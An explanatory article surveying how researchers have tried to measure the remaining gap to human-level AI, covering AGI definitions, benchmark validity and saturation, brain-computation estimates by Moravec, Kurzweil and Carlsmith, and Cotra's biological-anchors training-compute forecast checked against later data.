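# How researchers have tried to measure the remaining gap to human-level AI

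## What it takes to measure a distance to human-level AI

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across a broad range of abilities or work. Authors disagree about which abilities, which work and which people they mean, and this causes much of the difficulty in measuring it. Most recent writing calls it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). The ambition goes back at least to the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field. Researchers have wondered how far off human-level AI is for about as long, and have answered in operations per second, test scores, survey medians, hours of human work and shares of the labour market.

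People want a number because they have to make decisions before they know how far away human-level AI is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, mentions officials setting national policy, investors allocating capital and laboratory heads planning research. Sarma and colleagues also want measurements to serve as tripwires. Planners who had assumed a long wait should reconsider if AI systems can finish software projects of several weeks on their own, or if they substantially automate more than half of AI research. In wargames from 2024 that the review cites, participants' policy advice varied dramatically with the definition of AGI they used and the lead time they thought they had.

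(Not every decision needs the number. A system could be dangerous in biology or hacking well before it is human-level in general, and several AI companies therefore tie their safety rules to particular dangerous abilities.)

Without an agreed measure, people looking at much the same systems could all be right about what those systems can do and still disagree about whether AI has reached human level. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answered yes in February. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the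 term AGI, used Astra that same month and found that it still lacked a creative spark, as Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*.

### The four parts of a measured gap

Measuring the gap requires an endpoint, a scale, a present position and a rate of movement. The endpoint is the value an author treats as human level. The scale is a measure that applies to both the endpoint and today's AI, such as computing speed or the percentage of questions answered correctly. The present position is where the best AI systems are on the scale now, and the rate is how fast they move along it. Dividing the gap by the rate gives the time remaining, and therefore a date.

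Suppose human level sits at 1,000 times today's value on some scale. Forecasters like to state such gaps in orders of magnitude, i.e. factors of ten, so this one is three orders of magnitude. If AI doubles its value every year, it needs about ten doublings (2 multiplied by itself ten times is 1,024) and gets there in about 10 years. If it quadruples every year, it needs about 5. In general:

years to the endpoint = log₁₀(endpoint ÷ present value) ÷ log₁₀(growth factor per year)

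Some authors instead give the rate as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double when it grows by a constant factor. Here the doubling times are 12 months and 6 months.

The growth rate affects the estimated date more than one might guess. If human level is a thousandfold away and growth is fourfold a year, the wait is about five years. A forecaster who assumes twofold growth instead would put the date five years too late. With the correct rate, the forecaster would have to set human level a thousand times too high to make an error that large. This calculation also assumes that the rate stays constant. If growth drops to twofold a year after the first two years, the wait is about eight years.

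Measuring AI's present position is harder than it looks, even though the systems exist and anyone can test them. Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system can give very different results when it attempts the same complex task several times. Its score also depends on the software and tools around the model, and they compare crediting the model for those tools to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Outside measurements also lag, because a new ability probably exists first inside the company that developed it, where outsiders cannot measure it.

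Measuring a distance also requires a scale with equal steps. The Celsius scale has them, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Exam marks don't, so someone who scores 6 out of 10 in maths is probably better at it than someone who scores 4, but we can't conclude that they are 50% better. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, argues that every existing measure of general AI capability has the same limitation, because scores put systems in roughly the right order but don't measure how much better one is than another.

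This is a serious objection to statements like "AI is halfway to human level" or "progress is slowing down", but it matters less for a dated forecast. Stretching or squeezing a scale doesn't change the day AI crosses the endpoint, as long as the order of values stays the same. It does change which curve looks smooth enough to extend. So a forecaster can use a scale with uneven steps if the trend along it has been steady and stays steady, though nothing about the scale guarantees that it will.

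### Kinds of endpoint

The oldest kind of endpoint is behaving like a person. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed testing for this through typed conversation. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that GPT-4.5 passed the test in March 2025, when judges took it for the human 73% of the time.

Other authors list cognitive abilities and ask whether AI matches people on each. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind list ten: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and steering one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving and social cognition. They allow more than one threshold. A system above the human median on all ten matches at least half the people in the sample on each ability, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost everyone. By either standard,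 a system reaches human level only when its weakest ability does, which can make the date much later. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which uses a different list of ten, found the models available then proficient in fields that depend on knowledge but critically weak at storing long-term memories.

A third possible endpoint is paid work. OpenAI's charter refers to "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had earlier proposed a similar "employment test". This endpoint could mean AI that is able to do the jobs or AI that actually does them. In *Position*, which set out Google DeepMind's "levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) insist on the first meaning, because law, ethics and social resistance can keep a capable system out of a job. The two can be decades apart. Sarma and colleagues note that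 American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector, though they expect software to spread faster. They also discuss a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some of that 69-year gap must come from the wording of the questions, because it is hard to see why employers would wait that long to use machines that are already better at everything.

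The last kind compares hardware rather than behaviour. Researchers estimate how much computation the human brain performs and when computers will perform as much. This approach is attractive because computing power is comparatively easy to observe. But computing power is only an input, and Sarma and colleagues call such thresholds crude because a given amount of computation does not determine what a system can do. Computers might reach the brain's speed years before anyone knows what program to run on them, or an efficient program might need far less computation than the brain performs.

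So the endpoints can be reached in almost any order, and guesses about the order have not been reliable. *What is AGI?* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, ranked four tests by apparent difficulty: fooling judges in conversation, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree as a robot student, and doing economically important jobs. It ranked making coffee as easier than earning the degree. But Morris and colleagues remarked in 2023 that physical skills seemed to be lagging behind the rest, and by 2026 Chen and colleagues credited language models with solving PhD-level problems in several fields.

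In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against several families of AGI definitions. The claim held under a definition based on task performance but failed under definitions based on levels of capability, on psychological test batteries and on how efficiently a system learns new skills. It could not be settled under the economic definition because there was too little evidence about AI replacing workers. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the individual results may not last, though the definitions will probably continue to give different results. Aguilera Briones writes that three prominent definitions describe three different quantities, not three estimates of one.

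### Benchmarks and human baselines

Many of the scales now in use are benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems and as evidence about some broader ability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. Answers must match the correct answer exactly, and researchers use the scores as evidence about multi-step mathematical reasoning.

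A test has construct validity, a term from psychological testing, if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Failures can be hard to notice. For example, AIME, a school mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model that does well on AIME problems may still get the same kind of problem wrong when the numbers are bigger. Bean and colleagues, with a team of 29 experts, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 53% of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results.

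Only 32% compared AI with a human baseline, which is the score or time that people achieve on the same tasks. The rest have no human endpoint unless one treats a perfect score as human level, which it may not be. Where a baseline exists, the result depends heavily on who took the test. Burnell and colleagues want a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, working with the same instructions and tools as the AI. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question. A system that answers chemistry questions slightly worse than the median chemist would rank near the top of the general sample but in the lower half of chemists.

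Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the top systems score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, was for years a standard measure of language models. Several leading models now score above 90 on it, and the reports on GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 leave it out, as *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes, though developers can leave out a test for reasons other than high scores. A distance measured with a saturated benchmark will hardly change even if AI keeps improving.

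*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures how common saturation is across 60 language benchmarks. For each benchmark, it divides the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by the noise expected from a test of that size, which gives a ratio R. The saturation index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the top five scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the difference grows relative to the noise. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more, which the paper classes as high or very high saturation.

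That count depends heavily on how the formula treats the size of a test. To keep huge tests from dominating, it replaces the number of questions with its square root, so a test of 10,000 questions is treated as if it had 100. If the best model scores 92% on such a test and the fifth-best scores 90%, the expected noise is about 4 percentage points and the index is 0.78, which counts as highly saturated. With all 10,000 questions, the noise falls to 0.4 points and the index to almost zero. When Akhtar and colleagues tried this alternative on their own data, the ranking of the benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same band. The index also depends on how close the top scores are, not how high, so a benchmark can look saturated even when the top models all score low.

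Their paper is firmer in defining reaching human level and saturation as separate events. AI can pass the human baseline on a test that still separates better models from worse ones for years afterward, or the models' scores can bunch together while people still score higher.

### Three questions for every measure

The measures differ in endpoint, scale, position and rate, so we learn little from comparing their numbers directly. Their records are easier to compare, and three questions help reveal them.

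A dated forecast can be judged by whether it comes true, but many of the dates are still in the future. For those forecasts, one can check whether AI has moved along the scale at the rate the forecaster assumed, and whether later work has changed the endpoint.

An AI system can reach a chosen endpoint without having the broader ability that people expected to come with it. MIRI's post gives an example. Its author says that in the 1960s he might well have taken a car that drives itself through real traffic as a sign that general intelligence had arrived. Google then built a car that could do this but nothing else, using what he calls "cheats", such as mapping almost every road in advance with high precision.

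A scale has to stay usable as AI improves, so a twenty-year forecast needs one that lasts twenty years. When a scale fails, it is usually because it saturates. Sarma and colleagues find that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

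## Matching the brain's processing speed: Moravec, Kurzweil and Carlsmith

Forecasters who take the brain's computing speed as their endpoint usually extend the trend in computer prices to find the year when a machine that fast becomes affordable. The best-known of these forecasts are by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both expected affordable machines by about the 2020s, so we can now check most of their hardware predictions.

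### Moravec's retina calculation

Moravec needed a piece of the brain whose work computers could already do. He chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because neuroscientists understood it fairly well and robot vision programs did something similar. About a million nerve fibres lead from it into the brain, each carrying signals about edges and movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reckoned that a vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and that the retina processes about ten images a second:

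1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 10⁹ instructions a second

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so Moravec multiplied his estimate for the retina by that factor and got 10¹⁴ instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second).

He checked this figure in two ways. The first used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997. When playing chess, it was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of the estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, which would make the two figures consistent. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and one hundredth would have sounded plausible too. The second check compared memory with speed. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (the connections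 between neurons) stores one byte, the brain has about one megabyte per MIPS, which is also the ratio that computer buyers tend to prefer. Moravec explained this match by saying that people configure computers to work on a human timescale. That may be right, but it is weak support for the estimate.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure, and he expected their successors to pass it within a decade. He didn't expect human-level machines to follow immediately, because he thought nobody would spend tens of millions of dollars on a computer to do what any person can do. He instead estimated when enough computing power would cost about $1,000, and expected home computers to have it before 2030.

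That date depends heavily on the growth rate. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so computers had to improve by a factor of 10⁸, which takes between 26 and 27 doublings. Moravec reported that they had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. Applied from 1990, those rates give dates of 2043, 2030 and 2017.

Moravec's earlier forecasts were more optimistic. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls estimating in 1974 that the brain's work would take 10¹² operations a second, and thinking that an Apollo-scale effort could build such a machine in about ten years. His late-1970s essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* again allowed ten years to close a millionfold gap. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he started from the same estimate of 10⁹ operations a second for the retina,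 but scaled it up by the number of neurons instead of by volume. This gave 10¹³ operations a second for the brain, which he expected a $10,000 computer to reach by about 2020 or 2030. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. This raised the required speed tenfold, but the date hardly changed because computers had been getting cheaper faster than he had assumed.

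Anders Sandberg, a neuroscientist, questioned the scaling in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He argued that the retina may be a poor guide to the cortex, because the retina is flat and highly specialised while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network. He also preferred to scale by number of neurons. The brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which would lower Moravec's figure to 10¹² or 10¹³. But Sandberg's own rough estimate, based on signals passing between groups of neurons, was 10¹⁶. Moravec replied that evolution can make one large neuron as easily as two small ones, so it should get the most computation it can out of each unit of volume.

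### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil first estimated the brain's processing speed from the number of connections between neurons. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and an assumed 200 calculations a second per connection, to get 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second. He expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he repeated the figure and said that people disputed the software more than the hardware.

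In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil extrapolated from parts of the brain, as Moravec had. One of his sources was Lloyd Watts's simulation of human hearing, which needed about 10¹¹ calculations a second to locate sounds. Kurzweil took this to be the work of about a thousandth of the brain, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations a second for the whole. To be cautious, he adopted 10¹⁶, and Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005) quotes him expecting that speed for $1,000 by around 2020. He allowed about 10¹⁹ for copying a particular person's mind.

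Kurzweil allowed some time for developing the software. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, his book predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. His timetable in Computerwoche gives 2030 as the year machine intelligence matches the range and subtlety of human intelligence. His date of 2045 for the "singularity", when technical progress becomes too fast for unaided people to follow, also rests on hardware. He calculated that by the mid-2040s, $1,000 would buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, as many as all living human brains perform together.

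### Carlsmith's four methods

Moravec and Kurzweil each relied on a few examples. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed the evidence much more thoroughly in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and consulted more than 30 experts. He gives his answers in FLOP/s. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of them a computer performs each second. For comparisons this rough, we can treat one of Moravec's instructions as one FLOP.

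Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software. In a shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), he compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

He put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which is to estimate the cost of modelling the brain's own signalling. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 times and once a second, then 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals arrive at synapses every second. Carlsmith allowed 1 to 100 FLOP for the effect of each signal, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires costs about as much again. He thought that learning would probably fit within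 the same range, though he was less sure of this, and that slower or rarer kinds of signalling would add little. (Kurzweil's 200 calculations a second at every connection looks very generous beside these firing rates.)

Moravec's functional method estimates the computing power needed to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales up to the whole brain. Carlsmith found that the scaling factor could be from 1,000 to a million, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Estimates of the retina's weight also differ, with Moravec using 0.02 grams and another source giving 0.4. Scaling up Moravec's estimate of the retina's computation gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ for the whole brain, while starting from neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith also compared image-recognition networks with the visual cortex and got 10¹³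 to 3 × 10¹⁷, but he had to guess how much of the cortex's capacity is used to recognise images, and he calls the inputs "very made-up".

For an upper limit, he turned to physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

20 ÷ (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second

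If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s is enough. Assumptions closer to how digital chips do arithmetic lower this limit to as little as 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The limit isn't strict, because in theory a system can compute a great deal while erasing very little. Carlsmith still found it persuasive, mainly because the brain seems far less efficient than that. One firing of a neuron in the cortex uses over ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit.

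The communication method starts from how fast information moves around the brain. One rough comparison with the V100, a graphics chip often used for AI, suggests that 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less would be enough. Another, based on the ratio of communication to computation in eight supercomputers, gives 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't vet either estimate and gave both little weight.

Overall, Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was more likely than not to be enough, and he put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%.

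### Why the estimates are so far apart

Most of the spread comes from disagreement about how much detail matters. Carlsmith shows this by taking several models of when a single neuron fires and multiplying the cost of each by 10¹¹ neurons:

| Model of one neuron | Cost per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Simple unit, as in artificial neural networks | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
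| Izhikevich model, a simplified firing neuron | 13 FLOP every millisecond | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which includes electrical currents | 120 FLOP every 0.1 milliseconds | 10¹⁷ |
| Large neural network trained to imitate a detailed neuron model | 10⁷ FLOP every millisecond | 10²¹ |
| Detailed biophysical model | perhaps 10¹⁰ FLOP every millisecond | 10²⁴ |

The number of neurons is the same in every row, so the range of eleven orders of magnitude comes entirely from the choice of model. Neuroscientists have not agreed on which model is good enough. The retina estimates diverge for a similar reason. Moravec estimated the computation needed to detect edges and movement, whereas the newer networks are built to predict when individual cells fire, which takes 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation. Some of that is probably unnecessary, since nobody has shown that the networks must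 be so large. But Moravec certainly left out some of what the retina does, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light.

People who want to copy a brain need the higher figures. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means simulating a scanned brain closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated that a simulation would need about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a network of firing neurons, 10²² with the detailed electrical behaviour of each cell, and 10²⁵ with the cell's chemistry. Participants at a 2007 workshop on emulation seemed to think that the right level of detail lay somewhere between the first and last of these. Emulation needs so much detail because nobody knows which details are safe to leave out. The emulation figures are a poor endpoint for AI in general, since developers can ignore the brain's design if some other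 program does the same tasks.

### The forecasts against the hardware

The fastest supercomputers have passed all the main estimates except those for the more detailed emulations. The dates below are based on speeds in the TOP500 list, which regularly ranks supercomputers.

| Estimate | Operations a second | First supercomputer to exceed it |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
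| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Blue Gene/L, 2005 |
| Carlsmith, central estimate | 10¹⁵ | Roadrunner, 2008 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10¹⁶ | K computer, 2011 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, firing neurons only | 10¹⁸ | Frontier, 2022 |

Single chips took about a decade longer. Nvidia's P100 passed 10¹³ in 2016, the V100 passed 10¹⁴ in 2017 and the H100 reached about 10¹⁵ in 2022. The more recent B200 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang put the price of chips of its generation at $30,000 to $40,000 in 2024. (The later chips reach these speeds with less precise numbers than the supercomputers in the table use, so the comparison is only good to an order of magnitude or so.)

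Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in January 2025 at $1,999 and performs about 10¹⁴ operations a second. US consumer prices have roughly doubled since 1998, so the card's price is close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars. That excludes the rest of the computer, and the card only runs that fast on work that splits into many similar operations, but the deadline in Moravec's forecast was 2030.

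Kurzweil was much too optimistic about prices. By Carlsmith's figures, a V100 cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s, a thousandth of what Kurzweil had forecast for that year. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, his forecast was about 20 years early.

### Whether software followed

Moravec expected AI to improve about as fast as the computers available to researchers. His evidence was that the computing power available to AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because budgets for each machine fell as fast as computers got cheaper. When that power began to double every year, programs began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. John McCarthy, his doctoral adviser and one of the founders of AI, had instead taught that existing computers were fast enough and that the field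 needed new ideas.

The economist Robin Hanson pointed out that many AI researchers had avoided the areas used as examples (chess, vision and speech) because they seemed to need fast computers. Those researchers worked instead on problems where programs seemed to lack knowledge, and Hanson saw no reason to expect faster machines to help there. Moravec agreed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly got enormous machines, but maintained that under the conditions of the time computing power was "the pacing factor for AI".

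If processing speed were the only obstacle, the largest supercomputers should have been able to run human-level AI by 2005 on Moravec's estimate, or by 2008 on Carlsmith's, but nobody had a program that came close. This doesn't quite refute Moravec, who had said that AI researchers would have to wait for cheap machines. The true requirement may also be higher than either estimate. Because either explanation could account for the missed dates, the forecast is hard to test.

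Later events support a weaker version of his view. The language models of the 2020s are trained with huge amounts of text and computation, and they do well at many of the knowledge-heavy tasks Hanson had in mind. McCarthy's belief that the computers of his day were sufficient looks much less plausible. The $1,000 threshold turned out not to matter much, because companies run their models on expensive central machines shared among many users, so nobody needs hardware that matches the brain at home. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test in 2025, four years before Kurzweil's deadline, although hardware prices were far behind his schedule.

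Passing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is evidence that raw speed is no longer the obstacle to human-level AI, but the brain estimates don't predict when it will arrive. Carlsmith writes that even if his best guesses are right, AI as capable as the brain may not arrive "anytime soon". The estimates also aren't a minimum requirement, since a more efficient program could need less computing power. Falling short of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would therefore not have shown that human-level AI was impossible.

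A further problem is that running a trained system takes far less computation than training it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times as much. A computer performing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could classify the picture in a hundred-thousandth of a second, but would need nearly three hours for the training. The brain's speed is relevant to the computation needed to run a system, but doesn't account for the computation needed to train it. Training a system as capable as a person might take the same computer centuries.

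Moravec knew that training a robot would take more computing power than running it. He imagined factories training robots on supercomputers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the robots' own computers, then copying the results into each robot. But the date he forecast was for the robot's own computer. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra forecast when developers could afford to create the software, using Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's speed as one input to her estimate of the total computation that training would take.

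## Estimating the training compute still needed: Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) estimates how many FLOP it would take to train a "transformative" AI model, then estimates when somebody could afford them. Her draft became the best-known AI forecast of the early 2020s, and researchers can now check its inputs against six years of data.

Cotra calls a model transformative if running many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Such a model would make economic growth roughly ten times faster, so that the world economy would double in about four years. She therefore defines her endpoint by a model's effect on the economy, whereas most authors define theirs by an ability. She expected that such a model could either take over a wide range of jobs or do the hardest parts of science and engineering.

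### Six estimates of the training cost

Nobody had trained a transformative model, so Cotra turned to biological quantities that might indicate how much compute the training would take. All her estimates assume the algorithms of 2020.

The lowest estimate starts from a human lifetime. A person has lived about 10⁹ seconds by age 32, so if the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Cotra's central estimate, growing up takes 10²⁴ FLOP. That was only ten times what DeepMind had already used to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. But AI learns much less efficiently than a child (GPT-3 was trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text), so Cotra raised the figure a thousandfold, "somewhat arbitrarily". She also reduced the probability of totals below 10²⁷, reasoning that if training took so little compute, some company would already have done it. This raised the median to 10²⁸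 FLOP.

The highest estimate covers all the computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra took a tiny worm as the average ancestor:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Cotra thought developers could probably do better than evolution. By her figures, AlphaStar's training run used less computation than all animals' nervous systems together perform in one second.

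Three of the other estimates are for a neural network that runs about as fast as the brain. Cotra multiplied three quantities:

training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much as a person does in one second. Cotra assumed 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, ten times her figure for the brain, because engineers' designs may be less efficient than the brain. A network using that much compute would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. She estimated how much data it would need using a scaling law, a formula fitted to earlier AI models. With typical values, the formula gives 1,700 × parameters^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points.

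The length of a data point was her biggest uncertainty. She calls it the effective horizon length, and it is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. When a model predicts the next word of a text, a second or so is enough. When it runs a company, it might take years. Cotra therefore made three versions, with typical horizons of 32 seconds, 9 hours and one year. For 9 hours, or about 32,000 seconds, the formula gives

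10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁴ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP

She worked with a range of values for every input, and her median came out somewhat lower, at 3 × 10³⁴.

Cotra's argument for long horizons is that a transformative model would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. People got that ability through evolution, in which each test of whether an animal would survive and reproduce took months or years. But training a model may not need such long horizons, because human trainers can reward steps that usually lead to good results later, and skills that a model learns on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the game Dota 2 had a horizon of about 2 minutes and still beat strong players in matches of about 20 minutes, largely because its quick fighting made up for mediocre strategy.

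The last estimate also assumes a long horizon, but its network has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. It is based on the idea that evolution searched through compact genomes, each of which grows into a large brain. Cotra doubted that researchers could design such a network soon. She also calculated that, with this approach, training a model to pick up new video games as quickly as a person would have cost about $2 million, and nobody had managed that.

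| Anchor | Median training cost, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of how plausible each anchor is. For the last row, she assumed that nobody would build transformative AI this century.

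### When somebody could pay for it

Cotra forecast three trends, which the research group Epoch AI sets out in *Grokking Bioanchors*. She expected the largest training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years and level off after falling a millionfold. Algorithmic progress would halve the computation needed for a given level of performance every two to three years.

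As yearly growth factors, these are about 1.4 for spending, 1.3 for hardware and 1.3 to 1.4 for algorithms. Multiplied together, they make effective compute grow by a factor of about 2.5 a year. (Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If developers use ten times as much computation and their algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has grown twentyfold.)

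Combining these trends with the anchors, Cotra estimated a probability of about 8% for transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. When she announced the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### Dividing the gap by the growth rate

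The largest training runs of 2020 used around 10²³ FLOP, so the medium-horizon anchor was nearly twelve orders of magnitude away. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander compared the expected growth with what had happened, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year and that it actually grew 10.7-fold. Over twelve orders of magnitude, this makes a difference of ten years:

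12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 ≈ 22 years

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 ≈ 12 years

Counting from 2020, that is 2042 or 2032. The figure of 3.6 seems too high for Cotra's forecast, though. Her rates from 2025 on multiply to only about 2.5, and Alexander also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical computation alone. At 2.5-fold a year the wait is 30 years, which fits her median of about 2050 much better. The same division for each anchor shows how much depends on the growth rate:

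| Anchor | Year reached at 2.5× a year | Year reached at 10.7× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2033 | 2025 |
| Short horizon | 2040 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2046 | 2030 |
| Medium horizon | 2049 | 2031 |
| Long horizon | 2058 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2065 | 2037 |

These dates are rough because the division leaves out the faster growth that Cotra expected before 2025, which would make the dates in the first column earlier, and her limits on each trend, which would make them later. But faster growth makes the choice of anchor less important. The short-horizon and long-horizon dates are 18 years apart at 2.5-fold growth a year, but only 7 years apart at 10.7-fold.

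### Which inputs were wrong

Alexander took his figures from a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used data from Epoch AI. Cotra did well on spending and hardware prices. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* calls her figure of $1 billion for a training run too high, and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) gave a median of $35 million in a 2022 tournament. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes the tournament and finds that the superforecasters also differed substantially from Cotra on hardware costs and algorithms. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in 2025, cost about $400 million to train, which is 40% of Cotra's figure and about 11 times the superforecasters' median.

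Developers also trained their largest models for longer, which Cotra had left out. Her biggest error by far was underestimating algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but by the estimates Alexander used, they became 200% more efficient each year.

Cotra had relied mainly on *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They took six leading image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the accuracy a network called AlexNet had reached in 2012. The newest, EfficientNet-B0, needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet, so the computation required had halved about every 16 months.

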